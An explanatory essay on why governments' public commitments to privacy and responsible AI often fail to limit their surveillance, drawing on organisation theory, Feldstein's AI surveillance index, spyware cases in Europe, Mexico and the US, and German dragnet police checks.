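# Why governments' stated principles often fail to limit their use of surveillance and AI

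## What is a stated commitment, and when has a government broken one?

Many governments say publicly that they will protect liberty, privacy and human rights, and since the late 2010s a growing number have also promised to use artificial intelligence responsibly. Most of these governments also buy and run surveillance systems, which now use AI for much of their matching and searching. Researchers in political science, law and organisation theory have asked how far the promises limit what governments do. Some think the promises are only for show. Others argue that publicly professing a principle reduces a government's later options, even if nobody in the government believes the principle.

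An invented case shows the difficulty. In March a government signs an international declaration that its police will use AI with respect for privacy. In October its interior ministry buys software to compare the face of every passenger at the capital's main railway station with a list of 5,000 wanted people. Critics call the purchase a betrayal. The ministry replies that a statute authorises it, that the software deletes the faces of people not on the list, and that the declaration never mentioned railway stations. Both sides may have their facts right and still disagree about whether the government broke its commitment.

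A stated commitment is a principle or promise that a government or governing party has made publicly, in anything from a party platform to a treaty. A constraint is the difference that a commitment makes to what the government does. The March declaration is a commitment, but whether it is also a constraint depends on what the ministry would have bought without it.

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and looks for a close match in a database. Police can run it on a stored photograph after a crime, or live, comparing faces on camera with a list of wanted people. Automatic licence-plate readers are cameras that record the plate, place and time of each passing car, so a later search can reconstruct where a driver has been. Commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments, secretly takes over a phone and reads its contents, including messages that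 were encrypted in transit. In bulk collection, an intelligence agency copies large volumes of communications or records, mostly those of people it does not suspect of anything, and searches them afterwards. A promise to avoid "mass surveillance" may not cover spyware, because spyware intrudes deeply on one person, while the other tools can intrude a little on everybody.

### The kinds of commitment

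Governments can depart from some commitments more easily than others. Party ideology, the general outlook that a party presents as its own, is the easiest. A liberal party's belief in limited state power doesn't specify any system or date, so hardly any single purchase clearly contradicts it. A campaign promise is more specific, and voters can punish a government for breaking it, but only at the next election and only if they care more about the promise than about the economy or hospitals. Superiors can hold staff to an agency policy, such as a police force's rules on searching a face database or the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but the leadership that wrote the policy can usually rewrite it.

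An international declaration is a commitment a government makes in front of other states. Most declarations on AI are non-binding, so the states that sign them accept no legal duties or penalties. Courts can enforce a statute, and a government needs a majority in the legislature to repeal it. A treaty creates a legal duty towards other states that no national majority can change alone, although many treaties allow a state to leave.

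This order is only rough. An agency rule backed by a determined inspector can do more than a statute that nobody enforces, and the place of treaties at the top is open to dispute. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguishes two kinds of voluntary agreement between states. Each ruler's conduct under a contract depends on the other side keeping its part of the bargain, but under a convention, such as a human-rights accord, it does not. If one party to a trade deal cheats, its partner can withhold concessions, whereas a state gains nothing by spying on its own citizens in response to a neighbour spying on theirs. The treaties that bear most directly on privacy therefore lack the threat of retaliation that helps to enforce many other treaties.

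Most of the many commitments about AI rank low on this scale. In *Responsible AI*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) report that governments, industry bodies and universities have proposed more than 160 sets of ethical principles. They also describe a persistent gap between principles and practice, because the principles are abstract and organisations need concrete operating guidance. They focus on businesses, but a police force with a one-page statement on fairness and a new software licence is in much the same position.

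### When a purchase contradicts a principle

Defenders of surveillance argue that a government doesn't betray its principles merely by buying a surveillance system. Liberal constitutions and treaties seldom promise an absence of surveillance. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but allows public authorities to interfere with it where the law provides for this and where it is necessary in a democratic society, for purposes that include national security and the prevention of crime. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, not all searches. Liberal states also owe their citizens protection from violence. On this view, a system is consistent with liberal principles if a legislature has authorised it, an independent body oversees it, and it intrudes no further than its purpose requires.

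A list of the countries that own facial recognition cannot show which of them have contradicted themselves, because a commitment may allow the technology under conditions such as proportionality. Those conditions are the weak point. Someone has to weigh the intrusion against the benefit, and if that is the agency that wants the tool, using evidence outsiders cannot see, "proportionate" may mean little more than "useful to us". Wording matters just as much. A government that promises never to use live facial recognition breaks that promise with a single camera, while one that promises to use it responsibly can install a thousand without breaking its promise, because no number of cameras is irresponsible by definition.

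Where a government's conduct does depart from the plain sense of what it promised, the departure can take four forms. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Open breach | A statute requires a judge's warrant for spyware, and a police unit infects a reporter's phone without one. | Detection, courts and penalties |
| Use through an exemption | A statute bans live facial recognition except for national security, and the ministry classes every street protest as a security matter. | A narrower exemption, or outside review of each use of it |
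| Reinterpretation of the words | An agency that promised not to "collect" citizens' messages copies them all, and counts a message as collected only when an analyst opens it. | Definitions in the text, and publication of the agency's legal readings |
| Formal withdrawal | A new government renounces its predecessor's AI declaration and signs the contract a week later. | Notice periods, or a legislative vote before exit |

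A remedy for one of these forms often does nothing for another. Heavier fines will not affect a ministry that relies on a national-security exemption, a clause that takes defence or intelligence activity outside the scope of a law or pledge, because the ministry has broken no rule. A better definition of "collect" will not stop a police unit that ignores existing definitions. Formal withdrawal is at least visible, so voters, courts and allies can respond. That is hard to do when the promise stays on a website but a classified memorandum has changed its meaning. One system can also pass through several of these forms, beginning as an open breach and ending, after a scandal, as an exemption that the legislature has written into law.

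### What would have happened otherwise

We can know whether a government kept a promise without knowing how much the promise constrained it. The constraint is the amount of surveillance there would have been without the promise minus the amount there was with it. Suppose a city promises to install no facial recognition cameras and then installs 40. It has broken its promise, but if it would otherwise have installed 400, the promise still prevented 360. A neighbouring town makes the same promise and keeps it, but the town never had the money for cameras or any wish to own them, so its promise prevented none.

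The trouble is that nobody can observe the first term of that subtraction. Researchers have to estimate it, and each way of doing so has a characteristic error:

- They can compare governments that made a commitment with similar governments that did not. Governments choose their commitments, however, and those that expect to find a promise easy may be the quickest to make it, which makes promises look more effective than they are. Students of human-rights treaties have struggled with this problem for decades.
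- They can compare the same government before and after. Cameras and software grow cheaper every year, so surveillance may rise after a pledge even when the pledge has slowed it down, and a useful promise then looks useless.
- They can search for documents in which officials dropped or changed a plan because of a commitment. This is the most direct evidence, but it misses every plan that officials never wrote down because they knew it would fail.

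Secrecy makes all three harder, since the amount of spyware or bulk collection that a state actually uses is often hidden too.

The subtraction can also give a negative result. A government might carry out more surveillance because it made a reassuring promise, if the promise quiets people who would otherwise have objected. Social scientists have arguments for zero, negative and positive results, and most of the later disputes about surveillance and AI concern which result fits.

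### Decoupling and organised hypocrisy

The case for zero comes from the sociology of organisations. Many organisations have elaborate rules, offices and programmes that seem to have little effect on daily work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that organisations adopt such structures partly because society regards them as proper. The usual explanation had been that formal structure coordinates work efficiently. A hospital or school with the expected departments and policies gains legitimacy and money, whether or not the policies improve anything.

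Rules adopted for show can get in the way of the job. Meyer and Rowan considered several ways out. An organisation could refuse the rules, but then it would lose support. It could admit cynically that the rules do not fit the work, but that would destroy the legitimacy it was after. It could promise reform, but that amounts to admitting that the present arrangement is wrong. The stable solution is decoupling, which means adopting a formal rule or principle while everyday practice goes on largely unaffected. In the organisations Meyer and Rowan describe, managers delegate the work to professionals and do not look closely. Goals become vague, so hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them. Data on results disappear from view, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate because they also find it easier to accept credentials than to check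 them.

Meyer and Rowan did not think decoupling was fraudulent. They thought people inside a decoupled organisation mostly act in good faith and assume that their colleagues do too. Their article presents a theory, illustrated largely with examples from schools and hospitals, and does not test it on police or intelligence agencies. If the theory applies to those agencies, an AI ethics policy with an ethics officer, a vague standard and no audit would be a likely place to find decoupling, because it has the features they listed. They also remarked that US federal authorities had usually evaluated programmes they only partly controlled, not those they fully controlled.

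The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) that organisations produce talk, decisions and products. When the groups they depend on make incompatible demands, they can satisfy one group with talk, another with a decision and a third with what they actually do. Governments have particular reason to behave like this because they cannot choose their public, whereas a company can sometimes look for customers who all want the same thing. A government's stated principles may therefore fail to limit what it does.

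Brunsson's best example is a Swedish city whose voters wanted many investments but whose budget could pay for about one. Before an election, the leading politicians drew up a list of 44 projects with a new school at the top, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. A month later they adopted a budget that left out the school and included four projects from the revised list, two from the top and two from the bottom. The following year the city built only a new town hall. In the meantime, supporters of many projects had heard politicians back them in speeches or seen them included in a budget.

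This can happen without any individual being two-faced, because different departments produce the talk and the products, and each can be consistent. In the invented case at the beginning, diplomats could have signed the declaration and police procurement officers could have bought the software, without either group saying anything it did not mean. Brunsson also thought that talk in one direction can make action in the other direction easier. He noted that the most extensive nationalisation of Swedish industry came under a liberal government that took office in the late 1970s after 44 years of socialist rule. He offered this explanation with a "maybe", and a single government proves little, but the idea implies that a pledge to respect privacy may help make a new camera network acceptable.

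Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) developed the theme at book length from about ten years of empirical studies and interviews with managers. Krasner's *Sovereignty* (1999) applied it to international relations, where organised hypocrisy means that long-standing norms persist although rulers frequently violate them. Krasner's example is the rule that states should not interfere in one another's internal affairs, which he thinks every major peace treaty since 1648 has violated in some way. He argues that this happens because rulers endorse conflicting norms, such as universal human rights and non-intervention, and because they usually put interest first when a norm conflicts with power or interest. He expects the gap between norms and conduct to be wider between states than inside them, because no higher authority enforces the norms and because foreign and domestic audiences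 want different things. If he is right, international declarations on AI should constrain governments less than domestic law does.

Hypocrisy can be defined too broadly to be useful. *Organizational Hypocrisy*, an opinion piece in Government Executive (2006) that applied Brunsson's ideas to the US agencies responsible for the response to Hurricane Katrina, counted as hypocrisy any decision or action that conflicts with previously stated ideals, and found it in every organisation. Under that definition, finding hypocrisy in a security agency adds no information. It is more useful to ask how far the agency's actions depart from its stated ideals, and whether they would depart further if it had not stated them.

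### Why insincere principles may still bind

The case for a positive constraint does not require politicians to be sincere. The historian Quentin Skinner made it against Sir Lewis Namier, whose work taught a generation of British historians to distrust what politicians say. In *Moral principles and social change*, Skinner (2012) is willing to suppose, with Namier, that politicians profess ideals merely to make their conduct look moral and rational. He denies it follows that these ideals play no part in causing their conduct and can be left out of an explanation of it.

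His test case is Viscount Bolingbroke, who led the attack on the prime minister Sir Robert Walpole in the 1720s and 1730s. Organised opposition to the king's government looked close to sedition at the time, so Bolingbroke needed a justification that respectable people would accept. He found it in the traditional ideals of the Whigs, Walpole's own party. That choice meant he had to concentrate on Walpole's corruption and the standing army, which contemporary theory held were the instruments would-be tyrants used to crush liberty. Namier called such ideas "flapdoodle", but a review of Skinner's work in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Namier's followers never asked why it should have been "one kind of flapdoodle rather than another".

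A politician who wants others to regard a project as legitimate can try to describe it in approved terms, but some projects will not fit those terms however they are worded. The politician must therefore work partly at "tailoring his projects in order to fit the available normative language", as Skinner wrote in 1978 (quoted in Goldie, *The context of The Foundations*). A minister who professes liberal principles can defend a face-matching camera used to find wanted murderers, but will find it much harder to defend one used to find supporters of the opposition. The principle may thus limit how cameras are used without preventing their purchase, and a study that only counts purchases would miss this effect.

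Skinner points to one limit of his own argument in *Seeing things their way*, where he writes that language constrains us but is also a resource that speakers can use to reshape their world. Edling and Mörkenstam (1995), in *Quentin Skinner*, likewise stress that speakers can always transform their vocabulary. A government that persuades its public to call a protest movement a security threat can justify more actions, which is the outcome listed above as reinterpretation. A second limit is that Bolingbroke was out of office and could only persuade, whereas a government can act first and look for a justification later. The argument also depends on an audience. Bolingbroke had to win over readers who could see what he was doing, but an intelligence agency running a secret programme has to satisfy only the few officials, judges and legislators who know that it exists.

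## Do democracies adopt AI surveillance and spyware less than other states?

Researchers have counted AI surveillance and commercial spyware across most of the world. Democracies own AI surveillance slightly more often than autocracies do. They buy spyware less often, but dozens of them have bought it. If commitments to privacy and liberty constrain governments, democracies should own fewer surveillance tools than other states, because their constitutions usually protect private life and their courts and newspapers can embarrass a government that ignores it.

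### The AI Global Surveillance Index

The best-known count is Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recorded whether there was documented evidence that each of 176 governments used AI for surveillance, and if so, what kind. For each country, one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and campaign groups' publications. They ranked sources by reliability and accepted blog posts and similar material only after corroborating it. Most of the sources dated from 2017 to 2019.

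The team looked for facial recognition, "smart policing" software that uses data to direct officers or predict crime, and "safe city" platforms that connect cameras and sensors across a city to a police command centre. At least 75 countries, or 43%, had one or more of these. Facial recognition was in use in 64 countries, safe-city platforms in 56 and smart policing in 52.

Feldstein compared political systems by averaging three existing ratings of democracy on a ten-point scale. The cut-off points are in the notes to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the online version of the index.

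| Type of state | Average score | Share with AI surveillance, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 8 or higher | 51% |
| Electoral democracies | 5.0 to 7.9 | 41% |
| Electoral autocracies | 2.5 to 4.9 | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | below 2.5 | 37% |

Feldstein concluded that regime type was a poor predictor of which countries would adopt the technology, and that military spending was a better one. Of the 50 countries with the highest military spending in 2018, 40 (80%) had AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 (about 28%). Feldstein argued that states willing to pay for strong security forces will also want the latest tools, and that they tend to have more economic and technical capacity. But the ranking uses total spending, not spending as a share of the economy, so large, rich countries rank high even if they are not especially militarised. The link may have more to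 do with size and wealth than with attitudes to security.

The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) lists 97 of 179 countries as using AI surveillance, 22 more than in 2019. Of these, 78 had facial recognition in public places, 69 had smart policing, 64 had safe-city platforms and 38 had software that monitors social media. The 2022 edition added the social media category and dropped automated passport gates at airports, so the two totals are not quite comparable. Some of the 22 extra countries may also have already had undocumented systems in 2019.

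Democracies were still slightly more likely than autocracies to use AI surveillance. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein counted 52 democracies among the 97 countries that had adopted it. The V-Dem research project, whose classification Feldstein used for this edition, counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies in 2021, so 58% of democracies and 50% of autocracies were adopters. Adoption was highest among the 67 weak democracies and hybrid regimes that Feldstein classed as "swing states". Of these, 44 (66%) had the technology, compared with 47% of all other countries.

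Comparitech's newer *Facial recognition around the world* looked at 100 countries and found evidence of facial recognition use in all but three. Comparitech is a consumer technology website, so its scoring deserves less trust than Carnegie's, but it ranks the United Kingdom fourth among the heaviest users, with Brazil, Chile, India, Japan and the United States tied for fifth. When nearly every government has some version of a technology, having it doesn't distinguish governments that respect privacy from those that don't.

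### Why the index cannot settle the question

Feldstein's index recorded only whether a country used AI surveillance, because there was too little information to score how much surveillance each country carried out. A single showcase system, like the one Huawei gave to the French town of Valenciennes in 2017, could put a country on the same list as China. The index also doesn't distinguish lawful from unlawful use, so finding a murder suspect in a crowd counts the same as finding a dissident. Feldstein judged, from evidence outside the index, that autocratic governments were more prone to abuse the tools, and that the best predictor of abuse was the quality of a country's governance, such as its courts and its existing human-rights record. Democracies can abuse the tools too. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) puts Brazil among its examples of authoritarian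 use of facial recognition at protests.

Some of the systems may hardly work. Feldstein notes that Pakistani authorities installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, and that total crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater".

Wealth is a bigger problem for the comparison between regimes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only wealth affects whether a government buys AI surveillance, and that 60% of rich states and 30% of poor ones have it. Suppose also that 70 out of 100 democracies are rich but only 30 out of 100 autocracies are. Then 51% of democracies and 39% of autocracies would have AI surveillance, even though regime type had no effect on the decision to buy it.

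| | Rich adopters | Poor adopters | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 democracies | 42 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 51% |
| 100 autocracies | 18 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 39% |

In this example, democracies' adoption rate is 12 points higher than autocracies', roughly the gap in the 2019 index, even though democracy has no effect on any state's decision. If liberal principles had a modest effect, so that only 56% of rich democracies and 26% of poor ones adopted, the democracies' overall rate would fall to 47%, still well above the autocracies' 39%. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that democracies care less about privacy, even though they adopt less than autocracies of similar wealth.

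Openness distorts the figures in the same direction. If 60% of democracies and 60% of autocracies had the technology, but researchers could document 85% of the cases in democracies and only 65% in autocracies, the published rates would again be 51% and 39%. Feldstein left out eight countries, including Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, because the evidence of AI surveillance there was only circumstantial. Democratic police forces can be secretive too. *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU*, by the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the Finnish and Croatian police treated their suppliers' names as classified and that the Lithuanian police would not say whether they used the software.

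The index rules out the strong claim that liberal principles keep governments from acquiring these tools. It does not show that democracies are keener on surveillance than autocracies, though people often cite it as evidence that they are.

### What governments buy it for

The timing of government purchases gives better evidence of a difference between regimes. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies facial recognition in China. It links 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, to about 2.9 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, which show when local police bought facial recognition.

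The economists first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. Police purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras rose in the quarter after unrest in the same area. Something else, such as rapid growth, might increase both protests and purchases, so the economists also used the weather. Local weather affects whether people protest but gives the police no direct reason to buy software, so a rise in purchases after good protest weather suggests that the protests caused it.

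The study also used weather to test whether the purchases work. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. In the two years after winning a government contract, a firm produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. The study concludes that autocracy and AI innovation can support each other, because the regime gains control and its orders pay for better technology.

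The study covers a single country, where local officials have their own reasons to prevent unrest in their districts. It also measures unrest through news reports, so the same pattern could appear if the places that buy the most cameras also censor the most news. Still, it gives much more direct evidence of political use than a count of countries does.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a companion paper by the same four economists, identifies 201 deals in which Chinese firms sold facial recognition abroad and 128 in which US firms did. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The paper finds no such pattern in US exports of the technology or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding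 that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import facial recognition. This is consistent with Carnegie's index, because import figures leave out what governments buy at home, and rich democracies have plenty of domestic suppliers.

It is harder to tell whether the technology then damages democracy. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) reports that Beraja's data show no erosion in mature democracies after they imported surveillance AI, even from China. Weak democracies did slide towards autocracy after importing it, whether the seller was Chinese or American. But Olvera points out that the statistics can't show whether the software caused the slide or whether leaders bought it because they were already taking the country that way. In either case, existing courts and institutions seem to matter more than where the equipment comes from.

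### Who buys commercial spyware

Spyware is a clearer test of governments' commitments than cameras are. A safe-city platform can also manage traffic, but spyware is only for secretly reading someone's phone. Many governments that have bought it have also publicly condemned its misuse, so their conduct can be compared with their own specific statements.

*Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Brian Kot, 2023) uses an inventory that Carnegie compiled from public evidence. At least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023. They included 44 autocracies and 30 democracies, which is about half of the world's roughly 90 autocracies and about a third of its roughly 90 democracies. Firms in Israel or with links to it supplied 56 of the 74.

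Democracies do look more restrained here, and since they are richer on average, wealth can't explain the gap. But the data make the gap less clear in two ways. Digital forensics tools extract data from phones that police already hold, which is much more ordinary police work than remote hacking, so some of the 74 buyers may never have hacked anyone. The richest democracies also have intelligence agencies that write their own hacking tools, which an inventory of commercial contracts will miss.

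The market has grown since then. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that 80 countries had access to commercial intrusion tools in 2023 (SOFX, *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End*, 2026), and in April 2026 it put the number at about 100 (Michigan Public, *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*, 2026). On the supply side, the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other entities in 42 countries.

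### The European Union

In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that customers of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, had selected journalists, activists and politicians as possible targets. NSO's customers included several EU governments, all bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and by an EU charter that protects private communications. NSO told a European Parliament committee of inquiry, set up in March 2022, that it had sold to 22 agencies in 14 of the 27 member states and had since ended its contracts in two of those states.

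The European Parliament adopted its conclusions on spyware in June 2023 by 411 votes to 97. It found that the governments of Poland and Hungary had used Pegasus against critics as part of a wider effort to weaken opposition and independent media. In Greece, it found occasional use of spyware for political and financial gain, but no such wider plan. Someone there had infected a journalist's phone with a different spyware, Predator, and had tried unsuccessfully to infect an opposition leader's. The Parliament also asked Spain to fully investigate the hacking of Catalan separatists. Its conclusions were not binding, and its inquiry committee could not compel national governments to testify. Several governments told the committee little beyond citing national security.

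In Germany, a legal limit changed what spyware the police bought but did not stop the purchase. German newspapers reported in 2021 that the federal criminal police had bought a version of Pegasus with some functions switched off, because the full version did more than the country's constitutional court allows.

Since the inquiry, accountability has varied considerably between countries. In Poland, a later government reported that 578 people were targeted between 2017 and 2022, and prosecutors charged nine people on 3 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports that Tusk alleged the same day that NSO itself had access to the data Polish agencies collected. NSO denies that it can see what its customers collect. In Greece, a supreme court prosecutor cleared the state agencies in 2024, and a court convicted private businesspeople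 linked to Predator in February 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, describes European victims who have spent years in the courts with few answers while governments cite national security.

Pegasus spyware has also been used in Serbia, a candidate for EU membership. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that examines phones for traces of spyware, found with high confidence in *Targeting Democracy* (2026) that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protest movement. Identifying an infection is easier than proving who ordered it, and the group's investigation was still open in October.

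### Mexico

Mexico was an early and heavy buyer of NSO's Pegasus spyware. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who became president in December 2018, promised that his government would not spy on opponents as earlier ones had. He had personal reasons to mean it. Journalists found the numbers of at least 50 people close to him, including family members, on a leaked list of phones that had interested NSO's customers before he took office.

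The hacking continued in Mexico. A court exhibit in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO lists 1,223 users in 51 countries whom NSO's customers targeted over about two months in the spring of 2019. Mexico had 456, more than any other country. In 2022 Mexican digital-rights groups and the Citizen Lab identified two journalists and a human-rights defender whose phones Pegasus had infected between 2019 and 2021. Hacked army emails showed that the defence ministry had signed a contract in 2019 with the company that held the rights to sell it Pegasus. In 2023 The New York Times reported that the targets included Alejandro Encinas, the government's undersecretary for human rights and a friend of the president, who was investigating abuses by the army.

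López Obrador denied that the government was spying, saying that it did intelligence work, which was not the same as espionage. In the terms used earlier, this is a breach defended by reinterpretation, because it narrowed the word "spying" until it no longer covered the army's conduct. It is also possible that the president did not know about or control everything the army did, in which case his promise was sincere but did not constrain the people using the software.

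His successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, took office in October 2024. In July 2025, Mexico's Congress passed a law that gives security agencies wide access to public and private databases. That month, federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into Israeli press reports that businessmen had paid former president Enrique Peña Nieto $25 million in connection with the spyware contracts. Peña Nieto denies it.

### The US order and the Paragon contract

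The US government made stronger commitments against spyware than most governments. In 2021 the Commerce Department put the spyware maker NSO on a trade blacklist, and the State and Treasury departments later added visa restrictions and sanctions. Freedom House, which campaigns for political rights, called these steps bold. In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which forbids federal agencies from using certain commercial spyware operationally.

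Lee, Brown and Ansari (2025), three Democratic members of Congress, quote a passage from the order that covers spyware posing significant security risks to the US government, or "significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or foreign person". An agency may still buy spyware that poses neither risk. The passage does not cover the risk that US officials might themselves misuse a tool.

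Within 18 months of the order, in September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a two-million-dollar contract with Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company whose product, Graphite, can enter a phone without the owner clicking on anything. In October the Biden administration stopped work on the contract to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration lifted the stop in August 2025, and procurement records show that ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026. The order therefore constrained ICE for ten months, preventing something the agency had already decided to do.

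On 1 April 2026 the acting head of ICE (2026) told Congress that he had approved the "procurement and operational use" of technological tools against terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers who communicate through encrypted platforms. He had certified, under Biden's 2023 order, that the "specific tool" posed no significant risk of the kinds the order lists. His letter did not name the tool or describe the evidence for the certification. The order was still in force, and ICE claimed to be complying with it. But the official who wanted the tool had also certified it, so whether it met the order's condition depended mostly on his own judgement.

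Outsiders have not managed to check that judgement. In May the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told reporters that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that had acquired it, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). The department would not say whether ICE still had access to Paragon's tools through a third party. Such access is plausible, as the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the trade and as a gap in current policy, since searching contracts for the maker's name will not find them.

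Journalists have had little more success in getting information. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that ICE identified 673 pages of possibly relevant records and at first released 77, heavily redacted. According to one unredacted passage, Paragon sells only to agencies on an approved list, whose commitment to democracy and human rights it has vetted. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, complained in a letter of 23 July 2026 that ICE and its parent department had not answered requests for a briefing dating back to December 2025 (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026). He asked how many times agents had used Graphite against people in the United States and gave ICE until 7 August to reply.

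Other parts of the US position have also weakened. In December 2025 the Treasury removed sanctions from three senior figures linked to Intellexa, the maker of Predator. Michigan Public reports that NSO has hired Trump's former ambassador to Israel, David Friedman, as its chairman and has spent nearly $8 million on US lobbying since 2020. Feldstein told its reporter that US pressure on the industry had reached "a high-water mark" under Biden and was now eroding. The timing suggests that the change of party mattered, but ICE signed its first Paragon contract under Biden, and the FBI tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, under both Trump and Biden.

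### The Pall Mall code

In February 2024, Britain and France began a joint effort to curb misuse of commercial hacking tools. The first conference brought together states, technology firms, researchers and campaigners and ended in a declaration, according to Annabel W's *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, written for the UK's cyber security agency. A second conference, in Paris in April 2025, produced a code of practice for states. States that support the code say they will use such tools lawfully and precisely, put them under independent oversight, choose suppliers carefully, and hold abusers to account. The code is non-binding and creates no inspectors.

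Twenty-one states backed the code at first, and the US State Department said soon afterwards that the United States would join. Israel, where NSO and Paragon were founded, did not sign. Greece, Italy and Poland signed, although all three had recent spyware scandals. Governments in the middle of a scandal have the most reason to accept new rules, sincerely or for show, and a code signed only by countries with clean records would have changed very little. The three signatures are therefore not necessarily the organised hypocrisy a sceptic would see in them.

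Italy's conduct suggests that signing did not ensure the accountability governments had promised. Two months before the Paris conference, WhatsApp disclosed that Paragon's Graphite spyware had targeted about 90 of its users in various countries, including journalists and activists, some of them Italian. In June 2025, two months after Paris, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee reported that the security services had used Graphite, with legal authorisation, on activists who rescue migrants at sea. It found no evidence that they had used it on Francesco Cancellato, a newspaper editor whom WhatsApp had warned. Paragon said it ended its Italian contracts because the authorities declined its help in finding out whether someone had used the tool against a journalist. The government may have had good reasons not to let a foreign supplier into its intelligence records.

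The United States restarted the Paragon contract four months after the code appeared and lifted the Intellexa sanctions four months later. Neither act clearly breaks the code, because it lets states decide what counts as responsible use. Poland has done more than most signatories to pursue past abuse, but its investigation began before the code existed and had more to do with a 2023 election.

Nobody has yet shown that a government cancelled a spyware purchase because of the code, though such a cancellation would rarely become public. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, argues that states should work towards a binding and enforceable framework. A binding treaty would share the weakness Krasner saw in human-rights accords, which is that violators face no threat of retaliation. It might work better for exports, because one government can refuse to license a sale to another.

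## Does it matter which party is in power?

The amount of surveillance in a democracy depends to some extent on which party is in power, so parties' differing principles about liberty have some effect. In western Europe, right-wing governments have added police powers and restrictions more readily than left-wing ones. Party matters much less once a power exists, because governments on both sides have usually kept the powers they inherited.

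### Police checks without suspicion in the German states

When the Schengen Agreement took effect on 26 March 1995, Germany stopped checking travellers at its borders with the other member countries. Five weeks later, as a substitute, Bavaria allowed its police to stop and check anyone within about 30 kilometres of the national border without suspecting them of a crime. Germans call this *Schleierfahndung*, or dragnet control. Like a camera network, it subjects everyone to scrutiny in order to catch a few, though it needs no software. The 16 German states make their own police laws, so the others each had to decide whether to copy Bavaria.

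Potrafke (2019), in *Dragnet-Controls and Government Ideology*, followed those decisions until 2017. For each state and year, Potrafke gave a score of 1 if the state introduced or extended the checks. The score was −1 if the state abolished or limited them, or if its government rejected an opposition proposal to introduce or extend them, and 0 in all other years. He rated left-wing governments 0, right-wing governments 1 and coalitions across the divide 0.5. With 368 observations, he then estimated an equation of this form:

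score = β × government ideology + controls + state effect + year effect + error

The state effects remove lasting differences between states, such as Bavaria's conservatism. The year effects remove events that touched every state at once, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The controls were growth in asylum seekers, in recorded crime and in unemployment, and none had a statistically significant effect.

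Potrafke estimated β at about 0.14, meaning that in an average year the score was that much higher under a right-wing government than under a left-wing one. The estimate was significant at the 1% level in every version. It looks small because nothing happened in most years. Over a term of four or five years it adds up to between 0.56 and 0.7, close to the 0.55 that Potrafke found when he compared whole cabinets instead of years.

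| What governments did, 1995–2017 | Left-wing | Centre | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced the checks | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Extended them | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Limited them | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Abolished them for political reasons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected an opposition proposal | about 10 | 0 | 0 |

Much of the result comes from governments rejecting dragnet controls, which right-wing governments had little chance to do because left-wing oppositions do not propose them. The gap between the parties is narrower if we count only introductions. The details still favour Potrafke's reading. In Saarland, Social Democratic (SPD) governments refused the checks until 1999, and the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU) introduced them within a year of winning. In Lower Saxony, the SPD rejected the CDU's version and passed a weaker one, which a CDU-led government extended in 2003. Potrafke concedes that the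 data cannot prove cause and effect. For example, voters may remove a government whose policing they dislike, and 16 states are too few for the usual statistical remedies.

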